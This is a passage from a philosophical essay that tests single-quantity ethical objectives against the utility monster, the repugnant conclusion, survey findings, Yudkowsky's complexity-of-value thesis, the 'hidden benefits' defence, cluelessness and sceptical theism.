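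Each revision therefore solved one problem but introduced another. Replacing entropy with depth dealt with the problem of heat, but depth is much harder to estimate. Subtracting the relative depth made extinction the worst result in the table, but it also capped the score at what humanity had achieved when somebody wrote *h*, so the formula no longer rewards further growth. Benthall's last variant, *g*\*, averages over many ways of computing the universe instead of using the fastest. By his account, it would favour a continuing process of moral reflection only marginally, and someone would have to choose the weights.

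Benthall said he aimed only at survival, and that people might still stub their toes. A critic then asked why one shouldn't simply tell the machine to preserve whatever *h* describes. Benthall answered that *h* can include everything that might matter, so nobody has to define the essence of humanity. But the direct instruction could use the same *h*, which suggests that any protection the objective offers comes mostly from the description of humanity and very little from depth.

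### The utility monster

The philosopher Robert Nozick's utility monster is a counterexample that a better measure would not remove. *Negative Utility Monsters* (Chappell, 2021) describes it as a being that turns resources into well-being more efficiently than ordinary people do, with no upper limit.

Suppose there are 100 loaves, 100 hungry people and a utility monster. Each person has a welfare of 10 with a loaf and −50 without one. The monster starts at 0 and gains 100 from every loaf. Giving each person a loaf produces a total of 1,000. Giving all the loaves to the monster produces 10,000 − 5,000 = 5,000, so someone who maximises total welfare must let everyone else go hungry.

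Chappell suggests that our intuitions may reverse if the monster starts out in massive suffering. If it starts at −10,000, the hundred loaves end its suffering by bringing it to 0. Feeding it still produces 4,000 more units of welfare than feeding the people, but the choice no longer seems so outrageous. This is a good reason to doubt that the original case refutes every theory that adds up welfare. But it doesn't show that only the total matters, because someone who gives extra weight to the worst off could feed the suffering monster and refuse to feed the happy one.

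The forum post *Humans are utility monsters* replies differently, arguing that humans are already utility monsters in relation to other animals. Anyone who thinks one human life outweighs the lives of a great many ants already accepts something like the monster's claim. Some people will instead conclude that we treat ants badly.

### The repugnant conclusion

Derek Parfit's repugnant conclusion requires only a large enough population, not an exotic being. As quoted in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), the conclusion is that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, other things equal, "even though its members have lives that are barely worth living". For example, ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total welfare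 of one trillion, while two trillion people with a welfare of 1 each have a total of two trillion.

Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, accepts this verdict and argues for it without assuming that totals are what matter. He compares three worlds:

| World | Population | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | the same people at 101, and 99 million others at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
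| Z | everyone in A+, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

He argues that A+ is better than A because everyone in A gains and the additional people have lives worth living. Z is better than A+ because it has the same people, higher total and average welfare, and perfect equality. If "better than" is transitive, Z is better than A.

Each step is hard to reject. Some philosophers deny that it is good to add happy people, but A+ is also better for everyone who exists in both worlds. Anyone who rejects the move from A+ to Z has to think that equality can make things worse. Huemer defends transitivity by considering combinations. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, and that none of the four affects the value of the others. Then A and C together beat B and D together, since A beats B and C beats D. But B and D together also beat A and C together, since B beats C and D beats A.

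Huemer also tries to explain why Z looks worse. People may imagine living in each world and choose the one they would prefer for themselves, which ignores how many others get to live. They also have little feeling for the difference between large numbers, such as five million and five billion years.

These explanations have some merit, but difficulty with large numbers can't fully explain the preference for A. World Z has only 100 million people, about as many as a large country, and many people would still prefer A. The suspicion that people prefer A out of self-interest is more serious, though a person can think A is better without expecting to live in either world.

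Maximising average wellbeing instead can still lead to repugnant results. Zuber and colleagues describe cases in which new people are added to a population whose wellbeing nobody can affect. Suppose a million people already exist at wellbeing level 0. Adding ten people at level 100 raises the average to about 0.001, while adding 10,000 people at level 1 raises it to about 0.01. Average utilitarianism therefore also prefers adding the many lives barely worth living.

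"What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?" states that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. Its 29 authors don't all accept the conclusion, and they disagree about why implying it doesn't rule out a theory. Parfit wrote late in his career that it had been a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions were implausible.

### What surveys have found

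Philosophers often call a verdict counterintuitive without checking how many people share the intuition. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments, with 5,776 participants in total, on how people judge whole populations.

In one experiment, 474 Americans each considered one of two worlds. In the first, some people constantly felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. In the second, everyone's life contained the same mixture of both feelings. On average, participants said that about 75% of the people, or of each person's time, had to be happy for the world to be better than nothing. Participants still wanted more happiness than suffering when the researchers made the two equally intense, which suggests that the result isn't only due to torture being more intense than love.

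Another experiment, with 461 participants, used cases closer to the repugnant conclusion. Some participants compared 1,000 people at level 100 with larger but less happy populations, while the others compared 1,000 people at level −100 with larger but less unhappy populations. Half the participants were told to answer quickly and half to think hard. The table gives the average ratings from those who judged happy populations, where 1 means the small population is definitely better, 4 means they are equally good, and 7 means the large one is definitely better.

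| Larger population | Total welfare compared with the small population | Quick answer | After reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | 90 times | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at 70 | 70 times | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 50 times | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at 50 | 500 times | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at 50 | 500,000 times | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Increasing the larger population from 100,000 to a billion changed the ratings by only about a quarter of a point. The researchers therefore expect most people would reject the repugnant conclusion. That seems likely, but no participant judged lives at level 1.

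Participants didn't consistently judge populations by average happiness either. In a study of 789 people, those who judged happy civilisations preferred 10,000 people to 1,000 at the same level of happiness. But they slightly preferred one billion to ten billion, perhaps because some worried about crowding despite instructions to ignore it.

In one study, 482 people compared populations with and without an extra group. Those who judged unhappy populations tended to prefer 1,000 people at a happiness level of −100 and another 1,000 at −90 to a population of only the first 1,000. Adding the second group raises average happiness, but it also adds 1,000 people who are suffering terribly. The same participants tended to call such additions bad when asked about them in general terms. No consistent ranking can match both answers, so a theory that conflicts with one of them isn't necessarily wrong.

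Other surveys suggest that people don't simply add up welfare. In *Partial Aggregation*, Kneer and Viehoff report three experiments with 383 participants and find widespread support for the intuitions behind partial aggregation. On that view, the claims of many people can sometimes outweigh a stronger claim, but no number of trivial complaints outweighs a death.

The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, reports that people asked about pushing a button to create a new world wanted about 100 happy people for every unhappy one. When the question was only whether such a world would be better than nothing, the ratio was about three to one. The Center campaigns for the prevention of suffering, but Caviola and colleagues also report that asking about the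 button raised the ratio.

Averages can also hide disagreement. A rating near 4 might mean that most people are indifferent, or that two groups hold opposite views. In the comparison with 100,000 people at level 70, the standard deviation was about two points on a seven-point scale, so many participants were far from indifferent. Of the 622 people recruited for that experiment, 159 misunderstood level 0 on the happiness scale, including 96 who thought it meant extreme unhappiness. The researchers excluded them, but including them gave the same pattern.

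In a summary of two expert evaluations for the Unjournal, Reinstein calls the research a strong start that needs follow-up. *Confidence in the premises of the Repugnant Conclusion*, a poll of readers of an effective altruism forum, is among the weaker evidence. Only 14 people gave a probability for the premise about adding happy people, with a median of 85.5%, and readers who choose to answer such a poll are hardly typical of the public.

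Surveys can show how common a judgement is and whether it survives reflection or a change of wording, but not that it is correct. *Zika, contraception and the non‐identity problem*, which reports a survey on a related puzzle, treats public opinion as a counterbalance that may lead philosophers to re-examine their reasoning. This is a sensible use of surveys, though a strong argument can also be a reason to re-examine public opinion.

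### Do human values have a short description?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a more general lesson from failures like Benthall's. Arbital's *Complexity of value* sets out his thesis that no short description of a goal would lead a powerful machine to produce acceptable results unless the machine also learned from humans. In his view, the goals we want machines to have are high in Kolmogorov complexity, which means that even the shortest program specifying them would be long.

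The thesis follows from three claims. Human values contain many independent facts, no simple principle generates those facts, and leaving out a small part of them can destroy most of the value. For example, a machine's model of a good life might include everything except that somebody has to be conscious to enjoy it.

The main evidence for the first claim is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. A utilitarian might say that we want freedom because it makes us happy. Arbital replies that a powerful machine designed only to maximise happiness would not need to provide freedom, because it could fill the world with brains set to maximum happiness. This shows that maximising happiness does not require freedom, but a utilitarian who accepts strange conclusions, as Huemer does,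 could accept this one too.

The argument for the second claim is that most strings can't be compressed. According to Arbital, fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be shortened to 990 bytes, and Bennett's counting argument puts the fraction below one in 2<sup>80</sup>. But this reasoning applies to strings chosen at random. Human values came from evolution and culture, so they might have a short description that is hard to spot, as the digits of pi do.

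One objection is that values must be simple because they arose from simple laws of physics. The usual reply is that simple laws can produce very complex objects, and a description of values would still have to specify which of those objects to look at. Arbital also discusses a short program that reruns whole evolutionary histories until it finds a species like ours. Even if such a program existed, it would need an unrealistic amount of computing and would create and destroy vast numbers of thinking beings. Human values would then have low Kolmogorov complexity but great logical depth, and the short description would be useless in practice.

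The third claim is plausible for consciousness but less plausible as a claim about everything on Frankena's list. A world without adventure, for example, would be worse but might keep most of its value.

A commenter on the Arbital page doubted that the thesis makes much difference to policy, arguing that even if everyone were certain they wanted only diamonds, it would be rash to commit irrevocably to one definition of a diamond. Yudkowsky's side replied that the difficulty also arises with modest tasks, such as getting a machine to paint all the cars pink without filling galaxies with pink cars.

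If the thesis is true, it counts heavily against maximising entropy, depth or other quantities that can be defined in a few lines of mathematics. It counts less against maximising total welfare, because "welfare" may itself need a very long definition. Someone could accept all three claims and still think that we should maximise welfare, and that view would still face the objections from the utility monster and the repugnant conclusion.

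## The defence that apparent harms bring unforeseen benefits

A defender who doesn't want to revise the measure or accept an ugly verdict can dispute the facts of the counterexample. Perhaps the wrong act only seems to increase the quantity, because whoever described the case left out some of its effects. The argument runs:

1. The objective seems to recommend an act that is clearly wrong.
2. The act would really lower the quantity, through effects missing from the description.
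3. So the objective forbids the act, and there is no conflict.

The unforeseen-benefit defence is also used in the opposite case, when the objective seems to forbid something clearly right. The defender argues that the immediate loss leads to a larger gain later. In both cases, the defender claims that the decent option has a hidden benefit.

The defence is sometimes correct. A forester who burns off undergrowth destroys living things but may save the forest from a much larger fire. The defence works only if the effects it says were overlooked would really occur. It also concedes that without those effects, the objective would recommend the act. Someone who thinks it wrong to hang an innocent man because he is innocent won't be fully satisfied by the reply that it would damage public confidence.

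### Murderers, dictators and useless knowledge

Vidal and Delahaye imagine a critic asking whether a murderer also deserves respect, since he is as complex a living thing as anyone else. They answer that the critic considers only the individual and only the imperative to preserve. The murderer has destroyed one complex being and endangers others, so leaving him free would harm society, but executing him would destroy his own complexity. So the task is to preserve both him and society, which they think modern societies generally try to do.

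Part of this is convincing, because some murderers would kill again and we can check how many do. But the answer uses no estimate of anyone's complexity, and it happens to match what many countries already do. A writer in 1750 could have used the same theory to defend hanging murderers, by arguing that each execution deters others from murder and so protects more complexity than it destroys.

Their reply about politics is more candid. Asked to compare a dictatorship with a democracy of similar complexity, they say we must consider which would produce more complexity in future. If totalitarian societies turned out to be better at this, "then they should be preferred". They think democracies are better at it, because democracies seem better for diversity, art and science, but they offer no evidence for this.

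The same defence appears in reverse in their advice to keep knowledge that has no present use, since it may be a burden now but useful later. Besides non-Euclidean geometry, they mention number theory, which became essential to modern cryptography, and the stretches of DNA that code for no protein but stay in the genome, where later generations might activate them. The examples are real, but they are all successes, and to know whether keeping everything is worthwhile, one would also need to count the theories that nobody ever used.

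Vidal and Delahaye also point out that stored data can clutter a system, which is a reason to delete it. So they can defend whichever choice seems right by citing either a hidden benefit or a hidden harm of keeping something. They admit that their ethics doesn't lead to simple solutions in practice, and that it is very hard to foresee which actions will increase complexity.

### The sheriff who frames an innocent man

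The philosopher H. J. McCloskey imagined a small-town sheriff who can prevent riots only by framing and executing an innocent man. The riots would kill hundreds of people, so maximising welfare seems to require the frame-up. *Utilitarianism For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), which has one essay on each side, discusses how far remote effects can help a utilitarian with such cases.

J. J. C. Smart, who defends utilitarianism, says that in real life there would usually be some chance of the frame-up being discovered, and that the resulting loss of confidence in the law could be even worse than hundreds of painful deaths. But McCloskey can stipulate that the sheriff has excellent evidence that nobody will ever find out. Smart concedes that a critic can always strengthen the story until the utilitarian must approve of the frame-up. He is unhappy about this and hopes that such a case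 will never arise.

He adds that we would probably fear a sheriff who could do this, and that a utilitarian might sensibly prefer to be too squeamish to do it. The hidden benefit then comes from the sheriff's character rather than from the act. This is a plausible reason to appoint squeamish sheriffs, but it doesn't make refusing the right choice in this case.

Judging general rules instead of single acts doesn't obviously help either. McCloskey (1965), in *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment*, argues that this version of utilitarianism also leads to unjust punishments. As Smart explains, an unjust system of punishment might be more useful than a just one.

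A critic can strengthen the example of the murderer in the same way. Suppose a great composer has secretly killed a hermit whom nobody will miss. He will never kill again, and he will write his best music if the police leave him alone. An ethics based only on organised complexity seems to imply that the police should leave him alone. Vidal and Delahaye could accept this, as they accept the implication about dictatorships, but they could no longer say that the objective matches ordinary morality about murderers.

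Sprigge (1965), in *A utilitarian reply to Dr. McCloskey*, answered that such examples lose much of their force because they are fanciful. He also argued that utilitarianism couldn't criticise existing moralities if it never conflicted with them. The second point is a good reason not to use the unforeseen-benefit defence too often, because if utilitarians always found some remote effect that restored the conventional verdict, their theory would never conflict with conventional morality.

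One utilitarian reply is that real slavery always produces more suffering than some workable alternative, so cases of beneficial slavery are merely imaginary. Lecture notes from the University of Maryland contain both this reply and the question of how it could be relevant. The reply is relevant if utilitarianism is only meant to guide people in the world as it is. But the claim that only welfare matters in itself also covers imaginary worlds, so an imaginary case can count against it.

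Sprigge's point has some force even when the example stipulates perfect secrecy. People's feelings about sheriffs come from a world in which frame-ups often come to light, and they may keep picturing that world despite the stipulation. This is a reason to trust the intuition less, though not to ignore it.

### Williams on convenient effects

Bernard Williams, who attacks utilitarianism in the same book, objects that utilitarians accept weak evidence for remote effects that support conventional morality. He thinks some of these effects are so implausible that nobody would accept them if they weren't "being used to deliver the respectable moral answer". His example is the idea that telling one lie makes the whole world less truthful. He argues that utilitarians would demand much better evidence for an effect that favoured an unconventional act, and that defending this difference by a presumption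 in favour of convention is hardly a utilitarian answer.

He tests the appeal to remote effects on the case of Jim, a traveller who arrives in a town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots the other one. If Jim refuses, all twenty will die.

The lasting distress Jim would feel after shooting a captive gives a utilitarian little reason to want him to refuse. If shooting is otherwise the best thing to do, a utilitarian has to regard this distress as irrational, and it is one man's distress against nineteen lives. Williams thinks a consistent utilitarian may have to ignore such feelings completely. Otherwise a majority's irrational discomfort at living near a harmless minority could justify removing the minority.

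The other effect Williams considers is precedent. Jim's act could do harm by example only if other people misunderstood it and copied it in situations where it wasn't for the best. People do misunderstand examples, so the effect can be real, but Jim's situation is so unusual that it's hard to imagine who would copy him.

Williams isn't saying that remote effects don't count. He is asking utilitarians to estimate them realistically, whichever side they favour.

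### When a hidden effect changes the verdict

Suppose the riots would kill 200 people, so framing one innocent man saves a net 199 lives. The table adds a possible hidden disaster, with made-up figures. The expected change is the difference that framing makes to the probability of the disaster, multiplied by the number of people the disaster would kill.

| Hidden disaster | Probability if he frames the man | Probability if he refuses | Expected change from framing | Overall result of framing |
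|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery ruins trust in the courts and costs 10,000 lives | 5% | 0% | −500 | −301 |
| The same, with excellent secrecy | 0.1% | 0% | −10 | +189 |
| An unknown chain of events costs 100,000 lives | 1% | 1% | 0 | +199 |
| The same, with evidence that framing makes it likelier | 1.3% | 1% | −300 | −101 |

In the first row, the defence succeeds, as it would for any probability of discovery above about 2%. The second row applies McCloskey's stipulation, and the defence fails. In the third row, the disaster is ten times as large but makes no difference, because it is equally likely whatever the sheriff does. To rely on a possible disaster, the defender needs some reason to think that its probability depends on what the sheriff does, as in the last row.

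Without such a reason, unforeseen harms are as easy to imagine as unforeseen benefits. Todd (2021) points out that a person you save might become the next Hitler, but might also become the next Norman Borlaug, the plant scientist credited with saving hundreds of millions of people. Smart argues that a man thinking of seducing his neighbour's wife can ignore what their remote descendants might do, since one might greatly benefit humanity and another might do it great harm. The same reasoning applies to stored knowledge, since a formula that somebody may one day need for a medicine may also be useful to a poisoner.

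A person who ignores this symmetry can defend almost anything. Tyrants who starve millions for a future utopia use the mirror form of the argument, claiming that a present loss will bring a later gain. Smart accepts that the atrocities would be right if they were known to be the only way to save hundreds of millions from something worse. But he thinks that tyrants treat possibilities as certainties, that nobody can make predictions on this scale, and that committing atrocities brutalises the people involved. He asks whether Bentham or Marx could have foreseen the atom bomb. This is a good answer to tyrants, and the difficulty of prediction should also make utilitarians cautious about relying on distant effects that happen to support conventional morality.

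A defence that can explain away any apparent harm also makes the objective useless as a guide. Suppose two people want to maximise complexity, but one favours prison for murderers and the other favours hanging. If each can assume whatever hidden effects their position needs, the objective can't settle their disagreement, and neither punishment could count as evidence against the objective. Critics make similar complaints about religious believers who explain every evil by some good beyond human understanding, and about biologists who find a use for every trait.

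### Lenman's argument from ignorance

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that our ignorance of remote effects is a problem for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009), his argument is that many acts, both important and trivial, affect which people will later exist. Such acts plausibly have vast effects that nobody can trace, so their foreseeable consequences are "a drop in the ocean". *The Cluelessness Objection* (Chappell, 2023) adapts one of Lenman's examples, in which a doctor centuries ago saves the life of a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler.

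Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, explains how the effects of a small act grow over the generations, and so why Smart was wrong to assume that remote effects usually die away like ripples on a pond. If you help an old lady across the road, both of you are in slightly different places for the rest of the day, and you delay other people by a few seconds. If one of them conceives a child that day, even a tiny delay will probably mean that a different sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is then born, who does different things for a lifetime and changes who else is born.

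Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to argue that the good and bad effects are unlikely to cancel out. If each effect adds or subtracts one unit, with equal probability and independently of the others, the total is on average about 80 units from zero after 10,000 effects and about 800 after a million. The longer the process continues, the less likely the total is to be smaller in size than the benefit of one safe road crossing. So we have almost no idea whether helping the old lady will actually make the history of the world better or worse.

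But people choose by expected value because they can't know the actual results. For every story in which helping her leads to an extra dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her does. If the two stories are equally likely, they add nothing to the difference in expected value, just like the unknown disaster in the third row of the table, so the choice depends on the visible benefit.

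Lenman objects that this relies on a principle of indifference, under which possibilities are equally likely if we have no more evidence for one than for another. The general principle leads to contradictions. If someone is about to take a book of unknown colour from a shelf, the probability that it is red seems a half if the options are "red" and "not red", but much lower if the options are all the colours. Greaves agrees that the general principle fails but thinks some restricted version must be right. Medical statisticians, for example, commonly begin with probabilities that favour no answer. She admits nobody knows exactly how to state the restricted version, but the matched stories about the old lady seem to be a clear case where it applies.

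Chappell's reply doesn't need the principle. If we know nothing about the remote effects, they give us no reason to prefer either option, so they don't counter the reasons we can see. Chappell also argues that what matters is "the size of the drop, not the size of the ocean", so saving a life is no less important when much larger things are at stake.

These replies protect maximisers from Lenman's argument, but they also rule out the vague version of the unforeseen-benefit defence. If unknown effects cancel out or give us no reason to act, a defender can't use them to reverse the verdict on the sheriff.

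Not all remote effects are unknown in this way. Joanna Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if we can't trace the consequences of each act. That could justify some of the presumption in favour of convention that Williams found suspicious. If honest policing has usually turned out better than dishonest policing, a sheriff has some reason to stay honest without knowing exactly what would go wrong otherwise. But this reason applies only if the sheriff's situation fits the pattern, and McCloskey can make his example unusual enough that it doesn't.

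### Bednets and conflicting evidence

Greaves sees a real problem in a different kind of case, where we have some reasons to expect an act's long-run effects to be good, other reasons to expect them to be bad, and no clear way to weigh them. She calls this complex cluelessness, as opposed to simple cluelessness, where every story about the effects has an equally plausible opposite.

Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Its high rating came from a calculation that counted only the deaths of children under five that the nets prevent. But saving children also affects the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Citizens may also put less pressure on their governments to provide health services if outsiders pay for them. These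 arguments aren't symmetrical, so there is no reason to think they exactly cancel.

A range of probabilities can represent such uncertainty. Suppose that framing the innocent man makes the 100,000-death disaster anywhere from 0.7% to 1.3% likely, while refusing leaves it at 1%. The overall result of framing him then ranges from 499 lives saved to 101 lost, so the objective gives no definite verdict. Greaves discusses a rule that permits an act unless another act is better on every probability in the range. Under that rule, the sheriff could do either.

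This doesn't help a defender who wanted the objective to condemn the frame-up, and the same uncertainty would prevent the objective from condemning many other acts. Chappell worries that a wide enough range would give us as much reason to support a "For Malaria Foundation" as the real charity. Chappell would therefore keep the initial judgement that saving a child is good until a critic shows that some other estimate is better. That seems sensible for someone giving a few hundred dollars, but less satisfying when we are confident that an effect will be large and don't know whether it will be good.

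*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

Cluelessness makes an objective hard to act on but not inconsistent, as does the impossibility of computing depth for every string. Chappell imagines having to pull a lever left or right, knowing that one direction will save the world but not which one. It would be strange to conclude that the fate of the world doesn't matter. The lack of guidance is a bigger problem for Vidal and Delahaye, who hope that even a robot could use their ethics, than for someone who offers a theory of what is good and leaves decisions to rules of thumb.

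### Leaving out what we are clueless about

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting aside the people for whom we can't tell which option is better, and deciding by the effects on everyone else. Its example compares giving to the bednet charity with giving to one that grants wishes to very ill children. Bednets are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise die of malaria, and a wish is worth 1 to another child. Future generations get 50 if resources last and −100 if they run out.

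If you pay for the wish, resources run out with probability 0.3, so the expected total is 1 + (0.7 × 50) − (0.3 × 100) = 6. If you pay for bednets, the probability is between 0.3 and 0.8, so the expected total ranges from 15 down to −60. Neither option is definitely better overall. If we set future generations aside, the total is 10 for bednets and 1 for the wish.

The figures in the example need a small correction. As given, they imply that bednets never make resources last longer, so future generations do at least as well with the wish as with bednets, and we aren't clueless about how the choice affects them. If the range starts at 0.2 instead, bednets might be better or worse for future generations, and the example works as intended.

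The proposal captures what many people do when they give to charity, but Kollin and colleagues admit that it can rank options in a cycle. In a made-up example of this, three policies affect three people, and a question mark stands for an expected benefit that could be anything from −10 to 10.

| | Dora | Emil | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 | ? | 0 |
| Policy B | 0 | 1 | ? |
| Policy C | ? | 0 | 1 |

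Between A and B, only Dora's result is clear, and A is better for her. Between B and C, only Emil's is clear, and B is better for him. Between C and A, only Fay's is clear, and C is better for her. So A ranks above B, B ranks above C, and C ranks above A.

Kollin and colleagues show that a version of their rule for sequences of choices prevents people from losing value by going round such a cycle. This solution still has serious drawbacks for a single-quantity objective. Ranking outcomes by one number was supposed to make cycles impossible, and now the ranking of options also depends on which people we know enough about.

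DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, summarises what he calls the unawareness argument and invites critiques of it. Unawareness means that many of the ways our acts could affect the far future have never occurred to anyone, which makes it hard to defend precise probabilities for them. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that a competition for such critiques received 76 essays. Elliott Thornley won first prize for an essay that challenges the argument by considering third options and mixtures of options. The judges didn't award an additional prize of up to $50,000 for an outstanding entry. This suggests that the question is still unsettled, but it isn't strong evidence that the argument is sound, especially as DiGiovanni was one of the judges.

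### What a legitimate use requires

A defender can still appeal to effects that a critic has overlooked, but should at least name the mechanism that produces them. Others can examine the claim that exposure would make people stop trusting the courts, but not the claim that "it would surely do harm in the end". Naming the mechanism also shows when the defence fails. If the harm depends on exposure, it disappears when exposure is impossible, and the defender then has to accept what the objective implies or give up the objective.

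Defenders should also support the mechanism with evidence, rather than propose it only to avoid the counterexample. For the sheriff, one could compare how willing people were to report crimes before and after a real frame-up was exposed. For the murderer, one could look at how often released murderers kill again and whether executions deter others. The evidence must meet the same standard whichever verdict it supports, and must include the hidden harms of the option the defender prefers.

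Finally, the defender should make a prediction before anyone raises the case. Vidal and Delahaye's claim about democracy comes closest, because they say which finding would make them prefer a dictatorship. To test it properly, they would need to choose a measurable stand-in for complexity and a time period before looking at the results. Their advice to keep useless knowledge could be tested in a similar way, using a random sample of mathematical papers that had no known application in 1900. Before drawing the sample, the tester would state how many of those papers must have gained an application since then to justify the cost of keeping them all.

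## Comparison with reasoning from purposes

People explained apparent evils by their hidden benefits long before anyone proposed maximising complexity. Theologians have argued that suffering serves God's plan, and biologists have argued that an odd-looking organ must have a use. These explanations are teleological, meaning that they account for a thing by the purpose it serves. Philosophers also call utilitarianism a teleological theory, but in a largely unrelated sense.

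### Two meanings of "teleological"

The claim that the heart exists to pump blood is a teleological explanation. Teleological ethics defines right action by the good it produces and does not explain why hearts or anything else exist, so a utilitarian can believe that the universe has no purpose.

Counterexamples to teleological ethics usually describe an act that would produce the most good but still seems wrong. Fink, in *Is the Right prior to the Good?*, discusses three and argues that none succeeds. In the first, from Bernard Williams, lying is always wrong, but one lie from you now would stop three other people from lying later. If lies are bad, teleological ethics seems to require you to lie. Fink replies that goodness may be agent-relative, so that your own lie can be worse, for you, than three lies by others. In the second, telling the truth now would lead *you* to lie three times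 later. Fink suggests that goodness may also depend on the moment, so that a lie now is worse than a later one.

The third, from Peter Vallentyne, combines two rules for rescuers. A rescuer choosing between two men must save the older, and one choosing between a man and a woman must save the healthier. Suppose the people in danger are an unhealthy old man, a very healthy young man and a moderately healthy woman. Under these rules, the old man takes priority over the young man, the young man over the woman, and the woman over the old man. No ranking by goodness can match these priorities. Fink answers that no plausible theory would include both rules, because a rescuer who could save only one of the three would do wrong whatever she chose.

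A single-quantity objective can use this last answer but not the other two. Suppose each person counts their own lie as 10 units of badness and anyone else's as 1. You would rank your one lie (10) as worse than three lies by others (3), but one of those three people would rank your lie (1) as better than the three lies (10 + 1 + 1 = 12). You both know how many lies each outcome contains and still rank the outcomes in opposite orders, so the amount of lying can't be the only thing that matters. Fink is defending a much broader class of theories, which he thinks includes every plausible ethical theory. Counterexamples may not be able to refute a class that broad, but they can still refute the claim that only total welfare or total depth matters.

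### The richest world with the simplest laws

In his *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held that God chose the world with the simplest laws and the richest phenomena. The idea resembles logical depth, which is low for both monotony and noise. But simple laws that produced rich phenomena quickly wouldn't yield much depth.

Leibniz used this view to explain evil. In the *Theodicy* (1710), he accepted that a world without sin or misery was possible, but thought it would be worse than ours overall. He said he couldn't show this in detail, since nobody can survey infinitely many worlds, and asked his readers to infer it from God's choice. A perfect being would choose the best world and God chose this one, so its evils must belong to the best world. His case for hidden benefits therefore rested on a belief about God rather than on any study of earthquakes or plagues.

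This argument fails if value is unbounded, because then there is no best world to choose. Leibniz thought God would then have had no reason to create any world. Almeida and Oppy, in *Sceptical Theism and Evidential Arguments from Evil*, think a perfect being could pick a world that was good enough. They imagine an endless series of evils and an enormous good that requires infinitely many of them. God could prevent the first evil, or the first million, without losing the good, but not all of them. Wherever God stopped, preventing one more evil would have made the world slightly better. They don't think this counts against God, because any stopping point would be arbitrary. But accepting this reply means giving up the claim that every evil is necessary. A strict maximiser can't use the reply, because they would have to condemn every stopping point.

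### Goods we might not see

The philosopher William Rowe gave the example of a fawn that burns to death in a forest fire. He could see no good that its agony might serve, and concluded that there probably wasn't one. Wykstra (1984), in *The humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering*, replied that failing to see something is evidence of its absence only when we would probably see it if it were there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* illustrates this with a doctor who drops a needle, looks at it and declares it free of germs. Germs are too small to see with the naked eye, and God's reasons might be similarly hidden from us.

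This position is known as sceptical theism, though an atheist can accept its sceptical part. In Michael Bergmann's version, we have no good reason to think that the goods and evils we know about, or the connections we know between them, are a representative sample of all there are. Similarly, a gardener who has grown only habaneros shouldn't draw conclusions about all hot peppers from them.

Almeida and Oppy object that ordinary moral reasoning depends on the same kind of inference. Suppose a woman can easily stop a murder. She has a strong reason to intervene, can find no reason not to, and concludes that there isn't one. If our ignorance of possible goods undermines Rowe's conclusion about the fawn, it undermines hers too.

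They accept that she could decide to act without being certain, if a hidden good were merely unlikely. But a sceptical theist won't call it unlikely or give it any other probability, so its probability could be anything from 0 to 1. In that case, as they put it in *Reply to Bergmann and Rea*, "practical reason gives you no advice about what to do". Moral reasoning would support letting the murder happen exactly as much as preventing it.

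Bergmann and Michael Rea had offered two main replies. The first is that theists know God has commanded them to prevent such evils. Almeida and Oppy answer that if God can have unknown reasons for allowing a murder, God can also have unknown reasons for giving a command that we have stronger reasons to disobey. The second is that our duties may not depend on what is best overall. You may have a duty to stop someone from kidnapping a child even if the child might grow up to destroy the world. Almeida and Oppy respond that if preventing such a disaster would justify letting the kidnapping happen, you must judge the disaster unlikely before you can know that you should intervene.

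The second reply seems stronger to me than they allow, because many people think a child's rights matter whatever he later does. But a maximiser can't give this reply, because if only the total matters, preventing the end of the world would justify standing by. Scepticism about hidden effects is therefore more dangerous for a single-quantity objective than for a religion that also has rules.

Scepticism can undermine theism as well. Simek (2025), in *The Limits of Skeptical Theism*, develops an argument by Nevin Climenhaga that if we can't say how likely the world's evils would be if God existed, we can't say how likely God is given those evils. Suppose the probability that God exists starts at 50%, and that these evils would have a probability of 10% without God and *p* with God. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of God given the evils is *p*/(*p* + 0.1), which ranges from 0 to about 91%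 depending on *p*, so someone who refuses to estimate *p* should be an agnostic. Simek adds that sceptical theists can't avoid this conclusion by limiting their doubts to individual evils like the fawn's death, because a collection of evils is no easier to assess than the evils in it.

An ethical objective has a similar problem. If Vidal and Delahaye answered a counterexample by saying that nobody can tell how an act affects complexity in the long run, they would lose their grounds for condemning killing.

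### Who arranges the benefits?

Almeida and Oppy don't think theists have to accept Rowe's conclusion. Someone with other grounds for believing in a perfect being can infer that the fawn's death probably served some unknown good, because a perfect being wouldn't have allowed it otherwise. If those grounds are strong enough, she can stay confident even after a long, fruitless search for that good.

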